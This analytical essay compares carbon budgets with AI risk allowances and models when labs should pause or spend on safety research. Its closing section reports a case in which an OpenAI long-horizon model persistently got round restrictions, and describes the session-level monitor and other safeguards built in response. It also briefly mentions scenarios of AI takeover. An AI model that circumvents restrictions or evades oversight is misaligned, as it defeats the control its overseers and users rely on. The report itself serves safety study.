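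Starting safety research early is a separate decision from spending the allowance early. In Goulder and Mathai's research model, research begins at once even though abatement moves later. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan likewise argues for doing safety research early, because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard still to come. (Gan calls this front-loading, but the word there refers to safety work and not to risk.)

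### Learning from restraint or from exposure

In Goulder and Mathai's learning model, people learn by abating, so the planner accepts a marginal cost above the shadow price τ:

C_A = τ + μG_A.

Now suppose people learn from the hazard they incur, r = E − A, for example by operating risky systems and studying what goes wrong. Avoiding one more unit early then means losing some experience, and the sign changes:

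C_A = τ − μG_r,

where G_r is the knowledge that one more unit of hazard adds. The planner now stops avoiding hazard while the marginal cost is still below τ.

The two-period abatement example above shows how much this can matter. Suppose the baseline hazard is 10 units in each period and the allowance is 10 units across both, so developers must avoid 10 units in total. Each unit of the activity that people learn from, whether restraint or exposure, lowers the later cost of avoiding hazard by 5 percent of its original level. The table gives early spending, then late spending.

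| Discount factor | No learning | Learning from restraint | Learning from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0, 5.0 | 5.3, 4.7 | 6.7, 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 8.0, 2.0 | 7.9, 2.1 | 9.3, 0.7 |

When people learn from restraint, the prospect of cheaper safety later nearly offsets the value of gaining experience early, so the third column is close to the second. When people learn from exposure, both favour spending more of the allowance early. A developer who avoids one more unit of risk early and one fewer later replaces a cheap late reduction with an expensive early one, and loses experience that would have made the remaining late reductions cheaper.

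As with abatement, the case for early restraint is stronger when the alternative is progress that arrives with time.

Some economists who write about AI already use "learning-by-doing" to mean learning through exposure to the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) defines "doing" as scaling up the technology, which teaches people about its effects but cannot be undone. Waiting at the same scale also teaches them something, but delays the benefits. Gan's review of earlier work cites Joshua Gans's (2025) finding that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. A reader who applied the climate slogan "learning-by-doing favours early abatement" to this literature would get the direction wrong, because "doing" here means increasing exposure.

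Koh and Sanguanmoo mostly study learning how dangerous a technology is, rather than learning how to make it safer. But they also allow for people fixing its harms over time, and assume that this gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology grows. Restraint then helps even if people learn nothing from it, because it keeps the technology at a scale where its harms are easier to fix.

In practice, people learn from both restraint and exposure. If they learn equally from a unit of each in the two-period example, total learning is the same however developers divide the allowance, because hazard avoided and hazard incurred add up to the baseline. The later cost then falls by half in every plan, as if progress came with time, and the best plan spends 6.7 early and 3.3 late. Learning is a reason for early restraint only to the extent that people learn more from restraint than from the exposure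 it replaces.

A developer can also choose between kinds of exposure. Suppose an open release carries 1 unit of hazard, and a restricted trial carries 0.1 units and yields 60 percent as much information. Ten trials would carry the same hazard as one release and could provide up to six times as much information, if later trials kept yielding something new. The argument for learning from open release is therefore strongest for failures that appear only at scale or among hostile users, which restricted trials would miss however many the developer ran.

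### When safer systems mean more activity

In the fixed-baseline example, if research halves the later cost of avoiding hazard, developers spend 6.7 of the allowance early and 3.3 late. They use most of it early because they leave more of the risk reduction until it is cheaper. But a fixed baseline assumes that developers would do the same amount of risky activity no matter how safe it became.

Suppose instead that they can choose how much activity to undertake. Let a be the amount of activity in a period and h the hazard per unit of activity, so that spending is r = h × a. In the early period h is 1, and research halves it to 0.5 for the late one. There is no discounting. If v(a) is the value of activity, the best plan satisfies

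v′(a₁)/h₁ = v′(a₂)/h₂,

which means that the last unit of hazard brings the same benefit in both periods. Late activity costs half as much hazard, so developers expand it until its marginal value is half that of early activity. How far they go depends on how quickly extra activity loses value.

| Value of activity | Early activity | Late activity | Early spending | Late spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
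| 2√a | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| ln a | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| −1/a | 5.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

If the value of activity is 2√a, extra activity loses value slowly, so developers do four times as much in the late period as in the early one. Each unit carries half the hazard, so they spend twice as much of the allowance. With logarithmic value, activity doubles and spending is the same in both periods. With −1/a, activity grows only 1.4 times, so late spending is lower than early spending. If activity could not grow at all, spending would be 6.7 early and 3.3 late, the same as with the fixed baseline.

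So research that halves the hazard per unit favours saving the allowance for later if activity more than doubles in response, and front-loading if it grows less than that. More generally, if the marginal value of activity is a^(−γ), the ratio of late to early spending is

r₂/r₁ = (h₂/h₁)^(1 − 1/γ),

and the direction changes at γ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ for consumption as a whole. At that value, halving the hazard leads to spending of 5.6 and 4.4, which is mild front-loading. But the use of a single technology can expand much more than total consumption does, because people switch to it from other things, so the value of γ for AI could well be below 1.

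Next, suppose the fall in hazard depends on what developers do. If they learn from exposure, the later hazard per unit is 1/(1 + 0.2r₁). If they learn from restraint, it is 1/(1 + 0.2r₂), since r₂ is the part of the allowance they left unspent in the early period. Without any progress, the best plan in every row of the table is to spend 5 in each period.

| Value of activity | Research halves hazard | Learning from exposure | Learning from restraint |
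|---|---|---|---|
| 2√a | 3.3, 6.7 | 5.7, 4.3 | 1.2, 8.8 |
| ln a | 5.0, 5.0 | 6.1, 3.9 | 3.9, 6.1 |
| −1/a | 5.9, 4.1 | 6.5, 3.5 | 5.3, 4.7 |

When developers value activity at 2√a and learn from exposure, the later hazard per unit falls to 0.47. If it fell that far regardless of early exposure, they would spend only 3.2 early and save the rest for the safer period. Because the fall depends on early exposure, they spend 5.7 early. Late activity is then 1.6 times early activity, but each unit carries less than half the hazard, so late spending is lower. In the last column, developers who value activity at 2√a do almost nothing at first and later do about 20 times as much.

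Learning from exposure leads to front-loading in every row, but it would not under heavy discounting. With 2√a, if developers would spend more than twice as much early as late without learning, adding a little learning from exposure moves spending later. This is because they already have plenty of exposure to learn from, and each unit of hazard they save now allows more activity later.

In all three rows, learning from restraint leads to later spending than learning from exposure. In the bottom row, however, spending under learning from restraint is still slightly higher early than late, because activity grows too little in the safer period to use the hazard that developers could have saved for it.

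### Whether survived risk should count

Carbon dioxide emitted last year is still warming the planet, but a 5 percent risk of catastrophe that the world ran and survived last year has no physical effect on next year's hazard. A developer that ran that risk faces the same future as one that ran none, so it is fair to ask why its remaining allowance should be smaller.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is a formal version of this objection. At each date, a planner weighs the value of more consumption now against the chance of losing all the future's value. The best policy depends on the current state of technology, not on past risk, and the planner doesn't set a total for risk in advance. With their illustrative values, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for a few more decades and then falls, and the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely from now on is about 65 percent.

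The best argument against renewing an allowance is that it was a commitment, made in advance, to limit the total risk. Suppose a society accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, uses half of the corresponding hazard, survives, and then grants itself a new 10 percent. Viewed from the start, the total chance of catastrophe is 14.6 percent. If it instead uses the full allowance and renews it each time, its chance of surviving seven rounds is below half. Toby Ord makes a similar point about humanity's whole future in *The Precipice*, where he calls for a "strict risk budget". *What is existential security?*, which quotes him, says that even a very low annual risk practically guarantees an eventual catastrophe if it never declines.

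Counting past risk also matters when the people who take a risk don't bear all of it. A developer might gain a lot by taking a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe while bearing only a tiny share of the expected harm. If each year without a catastrophe restored the allowance, developers could keep taking such risks until a catastrophe happened.

A safe year is some evidence that a system's risk is low. If a system is equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 20 percent risk per year, its expected risk is 10.5 percent. After one safe year, the 1 percent figure is somewhat more likely, and the expected risk for the next year falls to about 9.5 percent. That is a reason to charge the second year at a lower rate, but not a good reason to refund part of the first year's charge. Survivors always have this kind of evidence, so a regulator who corrected past charges for it would refund part of the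 allowance after every safe year.

If the objection is right, it changes the best timing as well as the accounting. Without a fixed total, a planner values avoiding each unit of hazard according to the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. This resembles Goulder and Mathai's special case in which every tonne does the same harm. In that case, research leaves early abatement unchanged, and learning from abatement always raises it.

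The resemblance is not exact, because the value of avoiding hazard depends on how good we expect the future to be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who expects faster growth is more careful now, since there is more to lose. Research expected to make the future safer and richer would therefore be a reason for early restraint, whereas with a fixed allowance and a fixed baseline it is a reason to spend early.

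Whether risk already survived should count against the allowance depends on what the allowance is for. A single planner who considers everyone's losses, and whom everyone trusts to keep doing so, has no reason to count it. It has to be counted if a regulator has promised the public a maximum total risk or divides that total among rival developers.

### Catastrophe ends the learning

Research on solar cells can continue even if the world overspends its carbon budget. An AI catastrophe, in the sense used here, would end all learning, so experience gained from early exposure to risk is useful only if the world survives.

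In the example with 2√a, this means weighting the late period's value by the chance of surviving the early one, assuming a catastrophe comes at the end of a period, after people have had its benefits.

| Total chance of catastrophe | No progress | Learning from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 5.0, 5.0 | 5.7, 4.3 |
| 10% | 4.7, 5.3 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.6, 7.4 | 4.1, 5.9 |

The correction is small for an allowance of 10 percent, and learning from exposure still favours front-loading, but for an allowance of 50 percent the correction is large enough to reverse the result. The years after both periods do not affect the comparison, because the chance of reaching them is the same however developers divide a fixed total.

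Developers can learn from exposure without suffering a catastrophe, as long as the smaller failures along the way resemble one. If the worst failures happen suddenly and without precursors, exposure adds to the hazard and gives developers little relevant experience.

### Hazard that rises with capability

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2050 will cause roughly as much warming as a tonne emitted today. The danger from AI systems is likely to vary more over time, because a more capable system can do more harm and is harder to control. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger in an 18-month period of rapid progress falls in the last three months.

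Rising capability can reverse the effect of research. Suppose that by the late period research has halved the hazard per unit of activity but greater capability has tripled it, leaving it at 1.5 times its early level. If the benefit from activity a is 2√a, developers then spend 6.0 early and 4.0 late, compared with 3.3 and 6.7 when capability does not change. This seems to favor using the allowance while systems are still fairly weak.

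More capable systems are also more useful, which is a reason to save some of the allowance for them. If each unit of late activity is worth 50 percent more, spending is 4.0 early and 6.0 late. The timing depends on how much benefit a unit of hazard brings at each date, and higher capability raises both the benefit and the hazard. If developers use up the allowance on weak systems, none is left when a system arrives that could, say, cure diseases.

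The comparison with carbon has another weakness, which is that closing a coal plant ends its emissions, but pausing AI development ends only part of the risk. Part of the risk from AI is what Nick Bostrom calls state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous system exists. The rest is step risk, which comes from each advance to a more capable system. Gan notes that a pause stops step risk but not state risk. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

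Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can lower total risk if it gets the world through a dangerous stage sooner. In their illustration, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If development stopped and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the world would use up a 10 percent risk allowance in about 105 years.

Slowing down is therefore not always equivalent to abatement. It avoids hazard if developers use the time to make systems safer, if they withdraw or secure the dangerous ones, or if they never take the next step. Otherwise they may spend less of the allowance each month but more of it in total.

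### Discounting over months

Heavy discounting over two centuries helps explain why learning usually raised initial abatement in Goulder and Mathai's simulations. In the two-period example, learning from restraint raises early restraint only if developers would avoid more than twice as much hazard in the late period as in the early one without learning. At 5 percent interest, this requires the periods to be more than about 14 years apart.

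The most dangerous stage of AI development may last only months or a few years. At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, a cost due in 18 months counts for about 93 percent of its full value. Over such a short period, discounting has little effect on the plan, and learning from restraint slightly reduces early restraint, as in the first table's row for a discount factor of 1. On this point, the climate simulations support early restraint less than they seem to.

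But rising hazard can postpone abatement as discounting does. Let the baseline hazard double from 10 to 20 units while the allowance stays at 10, so that developers must avoid 20 in all. Suppose the cost depends on the share of hazard they avoid, with the same cost for the same share in both periods:

cost = 50 × (share avoided)².

Without learning or discounting, developers avoid 4 of the 10 early units and 16 of the 20 late units, a ratio of four, well above the threshold of two. If each unit avoided early then makes late avoidance 5 percent cheaper, they avoid 4.5 units early. Their early spending falls from 6.0 to 5.5, and their late spending rises from 4.0 to 4.5. Learning from restraint therefore favours later spending here, even without discounting.

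A deadline set by a rival's progress can also make early months worth more than late ones, for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

### Measuring what has been spent

An allowance is of little use if nobody can tell how much of it is left. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* lists measurement among the ways AI is the harder problem, since people can measure warming objectively but not yet AI capabilities, let alone AI risks. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* makes the same comparison for auditing. Inspectors can put sensors on a chimney or check a plant's fuel purchases, but tests of an AI system always leave some behaviour untried, and incident records show a danger only after it has appeared.

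The two budgets also differ in what is uncertain. Scientists know fairly well how much carbon dioxide the world emits but are less sure how much more it can emit. A society chooses its risk allowance, so it knows the total exactly, but it can only estimate how much it has used. If the estimates are half the true hazard, a society that thinks it has used a 10 percent allowance has run a 19 percent risk.

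*CENTRY* (2026) proposes dividing an organisation's risk budget among datasets, hardware and models, and updating the estimate of how much of the budget each component is using as evidence arrives. This may work for ordinary failures, which happen often enough to correct a bad estimate, but a catastrophe that has never happened provides no such correction.

Engineers often deal with poor measurements by working with upper bounds. A regulator could count each system at the highest hazard that the evidence doesn't rule out, which keeps the total within the allowance as long as the bounds hold. They may not hold, because a bound covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 because its risk models, which some of the best-known economists in finance had helped to build, left out what went wrong.

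The timing question also returns when use of a system is counted against the allowance at an upper bound on its risk. Suppose better testing halves that bound without making the system any safer. Using the system then takes up half as much of the allowance, just as if research had halved the hazard, so developers who expect to expand their activity a great deal again have a reason to save the allowance for later.

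A monthly limit on risk would not avoid the problem, because someone has to measure the hazard each month. It can also allow a high total risk. Gan calculates that the main scenario's monthly ceiling and deadline together guarantee only that the total chance of catastrophe stays below about 77 percent, and notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit this probability directly.

Poor measurement is itself a reason to spend the allowance late. If the society whose estimates are half the true hazard plans to use half of its 10 percent allowance early, it will actually have used all of it by the end of the early period. If it then discovers the error, it can still keep within 10 percent by stopping all hazardous activity. But if it has spent the whole allowance by its own estimates before discovering the error, it has run a 19 percent risk that it can no longer reduce.

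## Economic models of pacing AI, 2024 to 2026

Some economists have modelled the pace of AI without borrowing from climate policy. Their advice ranges from faster adoption to a year-long pause. Much of the difference comes from whether they assume people learn as time passes, by using AI or through safety research.

### Learning whether a technology is harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time. Joshua Gans summarises their result as gradual adoption. In his own model, people instead learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

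A made-up example shows why the two differ. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody can scale it back once people have adopted it. Over ten years at full scale, a good technology brings $10 billion a year and a bad one costs $12 billion a year. Adopting it fully at once therefore loses $10 billion on average. If people will learn after a year which kind it is, however much they adopt, the best plan is to wait that year and then adopt fully only if the technology is good. This plan is worth $45 billion on average.

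If people can learn whether the technology is good or bad only by using it at a tenth of full scale, they learn nothing by waiting. Adopting that tenth for the first year is then worth $39.5 billion on average, even though it stays in place if the technology turns out to be bad. The gain comes entirely from the information, so it does not justify using more than a tenth. It also requires that people survive the bad outcome and act on what they learn.

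### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo put both kinds of learning into one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. Evidence about whether the technology is good or bad arrives with time and with scale, and the two can interact, for instance when a side effect of large-scale use takes years to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it tends to scale up too fast because it gains more than society if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad.

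The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst case across these possibilities, considering taxes as well as outright limits. The best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in, setting it at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself.

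No policy can guarantee a better result than the cap, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then even direct control of the firm would do no better. The cap guarantees at least this result because it leaves the firm free only to go slower. A firm that is keener than society to expand will hold back only if it has a good reason to wait, and then society gains from the delay too. A tax alone offers no such guarantee, since a firm that expects to gain enough will pay it and expand anyway.

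The adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that at every date the cap is the one the regulator would choose afresh on the current evidence. Some other policies have the same worst-case guarantee, such as the same cap plus payments to the firm for staying close to it. But those payments could push a firm with bad news to expand, so a regulator free to change the policy would drop them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, only the adaptive speed limit has both the guarantee and time consistency.

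A fixed risk allowance is not time-consistent in this sense, since a society may later want to raise the total. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best limit depends on the current scale and evidence, not on risks the world has already survived. The model also assumes that a bad technology does more harm the further it spreads, but that no catastrophe ever stops the regulator from responding.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

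The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group, which forecasts AI progress, offered the United States government four ways to slow its leading AI companies:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power, or compute, for outside customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
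- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research
- a cap on risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk

The group considers the cap the best of the four if governments can carry it out well, but also the hardest to carry out. It illustrates the cap with an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the chance that AI irreversibly takes control during this period is 75 percent. With the cap, the chance falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies would use up in about 17 months if each ran a hazard of 1 percent a month.

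The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group also expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above 1 percent. A company that followed this pattern would spend most of its allowance in the later months.

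The group argues that slowing down is worth most late in the period, because going too fast is more dangerous then and extra time with smarter AI systems does more for safety research and governance. Fixed compute shares add most of the extra time earlier, while systems are still fairly weak. In this argument, people learn from safety research, but the research improves only as AI becomes more capable. Developers therefore have to take the risk of building stronger systems before they can use them for better research.

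The AI Futures Project warns that a monthly cap rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low and may give them too little reason to do long-run safety research.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan reports it, slower progress could allow an extra year or two for testing AI systems, understanding how they work inside, and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also argued that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Extra time is therefore more useful now than it was then, but it will be even more useful later if the trend continues.

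### Hazard and safety knowledge in one model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* around the AI Futures Project's example. A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed their shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the 18 months. The hazard per month is

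[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state risk of operating a model of capability F for a month. k(F) is the step risk of each unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by Ḟ, the speed of progress, gives a monthly figure. S is safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and, if the knowledge lasts, of every later one.

Knowledge grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s) − d·Ḟ·S.

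In this equation σ(F) is the productivity of safety research when it gets its usual 5 percent of compute, and y(s) adjusts for a larger or smaller share s. The last term is the knowledge lost when a method that works on one generation of models does not work on the next. In the main scenario nothing is lost, and a month of research at the usual share lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since the lab might, for example, study models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so putting all compute into safety raises that share twentyfold but speeds up learning only 2.7 times. In the climate models' terms, people learn mostly from research and partly from the passage of time. They learn nothing from exposure itself, but when σ rises with F, accepting the risk of stronger models makes later research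 more productive, which has an effect similar to learning from exposure.

The scenario's numbers are illustrative judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Gan derived the 8.3 percent figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the very start, with no growth in compute, would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had attributed that fall to a risk cap, and saw the cap's advantage as its ability to slow progress late.

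Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of comparable outcomes at 5 to 10 percent. In the model, scaling the hazard up or down changes how much a pause achieves but not the best date for it.

### What a month of delay is worth

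Suppose the lab pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. The hazard that the pause saves is about

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge the month adds, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of keeping the current model in operation. A does the work that the shadow price of knowledge does in Goulder and Mathai's model, since an extra unit of knowledge is worth more when there is more hazard left for it to reduce.

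The table applies the formula to the main scenario, with safety research at its usual share. The month-15 figures follow from Gan's equations.

| | At the start | Month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained, m | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Hazard still ahead, A | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Benefit of the month, mA | 0.119 | 0.090 |
| Danger of standing still, w | 0.002 | 0.053 |
| Value of the month | 0.117 | 0.036 |

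At month 15, three quarters of the danger still lies ahead, so knowledge remains valuable. But the lab is now running a dangerous model, and pausing does more than twenty times as much harm as it did at the start. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. If the lab moves its idle capability compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and that point shifts to month 16.7.

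Later months of a pause reduce risk less than the first, because earlier months have already lowered the hazard. At the usual safety share, a 12-month pause at the start removes as much hazard as 7.5 months at the initial rate of 0.117 a month, or about 0.875. This lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

### When to pause

Gan then compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research. After the pause, the lab resumes its original path a year late. In every case, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent.

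| Research productivity by the end | Knowledge that lasts through the whole period | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

With constant research productivity and lasting knowledge, the best time to pause is at the start, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows and the first model is the safest to operate during a pause. The ranking of pause dates does not depend on how productive the research is, as long as a pause helps at all and a stronger model is at least as dangerous to operate as a weaker one. Tripling productivity does not change the best date. Losing half the knowledge moves it by only two months, for a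 gain of 0.03 percentage points, and both changes together move it to month 9.2.

By that date, a month of research produces about 22 percent more knowledge than at the start. About 14 percent more of that knowledge also carries over to any given later model, because there are fewer model changes in between. The same research therefore gives later models about 39 percent more protection. However, the lab has less protection during the first nine months and then operates a somewhat more dangerous model for a year.

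A pause at month 9.2 is late in calendar time, but capability has covered less than a fifth of its range by then. The lab has incurred only about 6 percent of the hazard it would incur at full speed, so nearly all the danger is still ahead.

This partly supports the AI Futures Project's claim that slowing down is most valuable late in the period. The group is right that better AI research tools are a reason to wait, although in Gan's scenario they change the best date only if early knowledge also fades. The group also argues that progress is more dangerous late in the period, but this mostly favors slowing down earlier. The greater the later danger, the more harm early knowledge can prevent, and the riskier it is to wait while a strong model is already in operation.

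The test is incomplete because it assumes that the lab stops altogether and keeps its current model running. Under the group's risk cap, a company would also have a reason to withdraw a model that proved dangerous. That would lower w, the risk of standing still, and make a late pause more attractive. A slower takeoff has a similar effect. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 31 to 25 percent.

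The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued for later pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). By Gan's account, Bostrom argues that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan let productivity rise in the model for this reason. But in Gan's model, even a threefold rise is not enough to favor a later pause without some loss of knowledge, so Bostrom's argument has the same limit as the AI Futures Project's.

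There are reasons to expect such a loss. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that alignment work becomes more relevant as superintelligent AI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques developers will use to build it. Researchers who experiment on the wrong kind of model may learn little that applies to the final one. McAleese added that more capable models may follow instructions better and behave more reliably, which could make the research easier.

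Pausing later also means that the lab spends its risk earlier. In the case where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the lab reaches the same capability in month 21 whether it pauses at once or at month 9.2. By then, it has incurred roughly 6 percent of its total hazard if it paused at once, and more than a third of a smaller total if it paused later. However, Gan looks for the lowest total risk and does not divide a fixed allowance.

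### Rivals and deadlines

A rival that is catching up limits how long a developer can pause. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore requires that the lab reach every level of capability no more than 12 months late. A lab that fell more than 12 months behind early and caught up later would break this rule, because the rival could have overtaken it in between.

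The deadline is fixed in the model, but a real rival might respond to the pause. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less advanced models to copy or steal. If so, a pause would push the deadline back somewhat, though a rival that sped up to take the lead would bring it forward.

A deadline can also make a monthly risk ceiling impossible to keep. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times their combined ceiling, so that risk has to halve almost six times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed,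 no plan can keep both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the capability research on that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent at the assumed productivity and 8 percent at 69 percent of it. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

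A ceiling on monthly risk can conflict with the aim of low total risk. When productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2, but starting then breaks a combined ceiling of 0.15 a month. The lab gains too little knowledge that early, and too much of it fades, to keep the last and most dangerous models under the ceiling. To comply, the lab has to wait until month 13.5, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 27 to 32 percent. A limit on cumulative hazard alone would allow the earlier, safer start.

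Gan also tested versions of the four AI Futures Project proposals, adjusting each to use a full year of delay. The pause in the table moves compute from capabilities to safety research. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent, and a minus sign means the chance rises.

| Assumption | Compute shares | Pause with safety research | Monthly ceiling | Older models for research |
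|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 59 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15 | 21 | −25 | −12 |
| Productivity triples | 63 | 55 | 65 | 19 |
| Half of knowledge fades | 47 | 42 | −2 | 0 |
| State risk continues after the takeoff | 64 | 56 | 52 | 30 |

Compute shares and pauses, which move compute into safety early, lower the risk in every row. The ceiling and the rule on older models, which delay development at a late stage, do well only when research becomes more productive or the danger continues after the takeoff. In the main scenario, the ceiling that the AI Futures Project prefers lowers the risk much less than the compute shares the project criticises.

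That result depends heavily on how the simulated lab responds to the ceiling. The lab runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, around month 13, and only then slows down and puts more compute into safety. It then spends many months close to the maximum hazard. The plan that begins with a year of safety research obeys the same ceiling, but its chance of catastrophe is 2 percent instead of about 65 percent. A future limit helps most if people start preparing for it at once, as with the carbon tax announced ten years ahead in Goulder and Schneider's model.

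An early pause can lower risk even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab later moves through the dangerous stages faster and runs less state risk in them. With a 12-month pause at the start, this effect lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk incurred while waiting outweighs the gain. The calculation assumes that gaining a unit of capability quickly is no more dangerous than gaining it slowly. If it is more dangerous, even an early pause could raise the risk. Gan notes that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project warn about this buildup of unused compute.

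### Early safety spending and late risk spending

In the companion paper on how labs allocate compute, Gan considers a lab that gets extra compute for safety by reducing service to its customers. The lab does not pause, and it reaches every level of capability on time. Gan asks when it should use the extra compute, given a limit on the total service customers lose.

The best plan Gan found starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety research. The share then falls in stages, reaching the usual 5 percent when capability is halfway to its endpoint. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. A constant safety share of about 15 percent reduces service to customers by the same amount but lowers the chance only to 58 percent.

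Early safety compute protects against more of the hazard than later safety compute and takes less value from customers, who benefit less from a given share of compute while total compute is small and the models are weak. Discounting favours using safety compute later, but this effect is far smaller than that of compute doubling every six months. If both shares can adjust, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month.

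The lab still uses most of its risk allowance late, when its models are most capable, but it spends heavily on safety at first to reduce the hazard later.

Rising research productivity can also reverse this result, but only if it more than triples over the period. The threefold rise in the pause comparison is slightly too small, and even in that comparison waiting was better only if knowledge also faded. The calculation assumes that the output of safety research depends on its share of compute, not on the amount. If output grew with the square root of total compute, growth in compute would no longer favour early safety spending, but the decline in the remaining hazard and the rising quality of service still would.

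## Where safety knowledge has come from, 2025 and 2026

In Gan's model, a lab learns about safety from research and the passage of time, but not from exposure to risk. Nobody has measured whether real labs learn this way, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of what their models had done wrong, how staff found out and what they changed. These accounts make it possible to sort safety knowledge roughly by source. Exposure here means running a system where its failures can reach the real world, which contained tests are meant to prevent. The other two sources are research on existing models and the passage of time.

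### What OpenAI learned from using a model

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model built to work on a single problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes behaviour that the company's tests had missed. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user. This one often kept trying, in one case for an hour, until it got round the restriction. OpenAI's safety checks mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions could add up to something no user would have approved.

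OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

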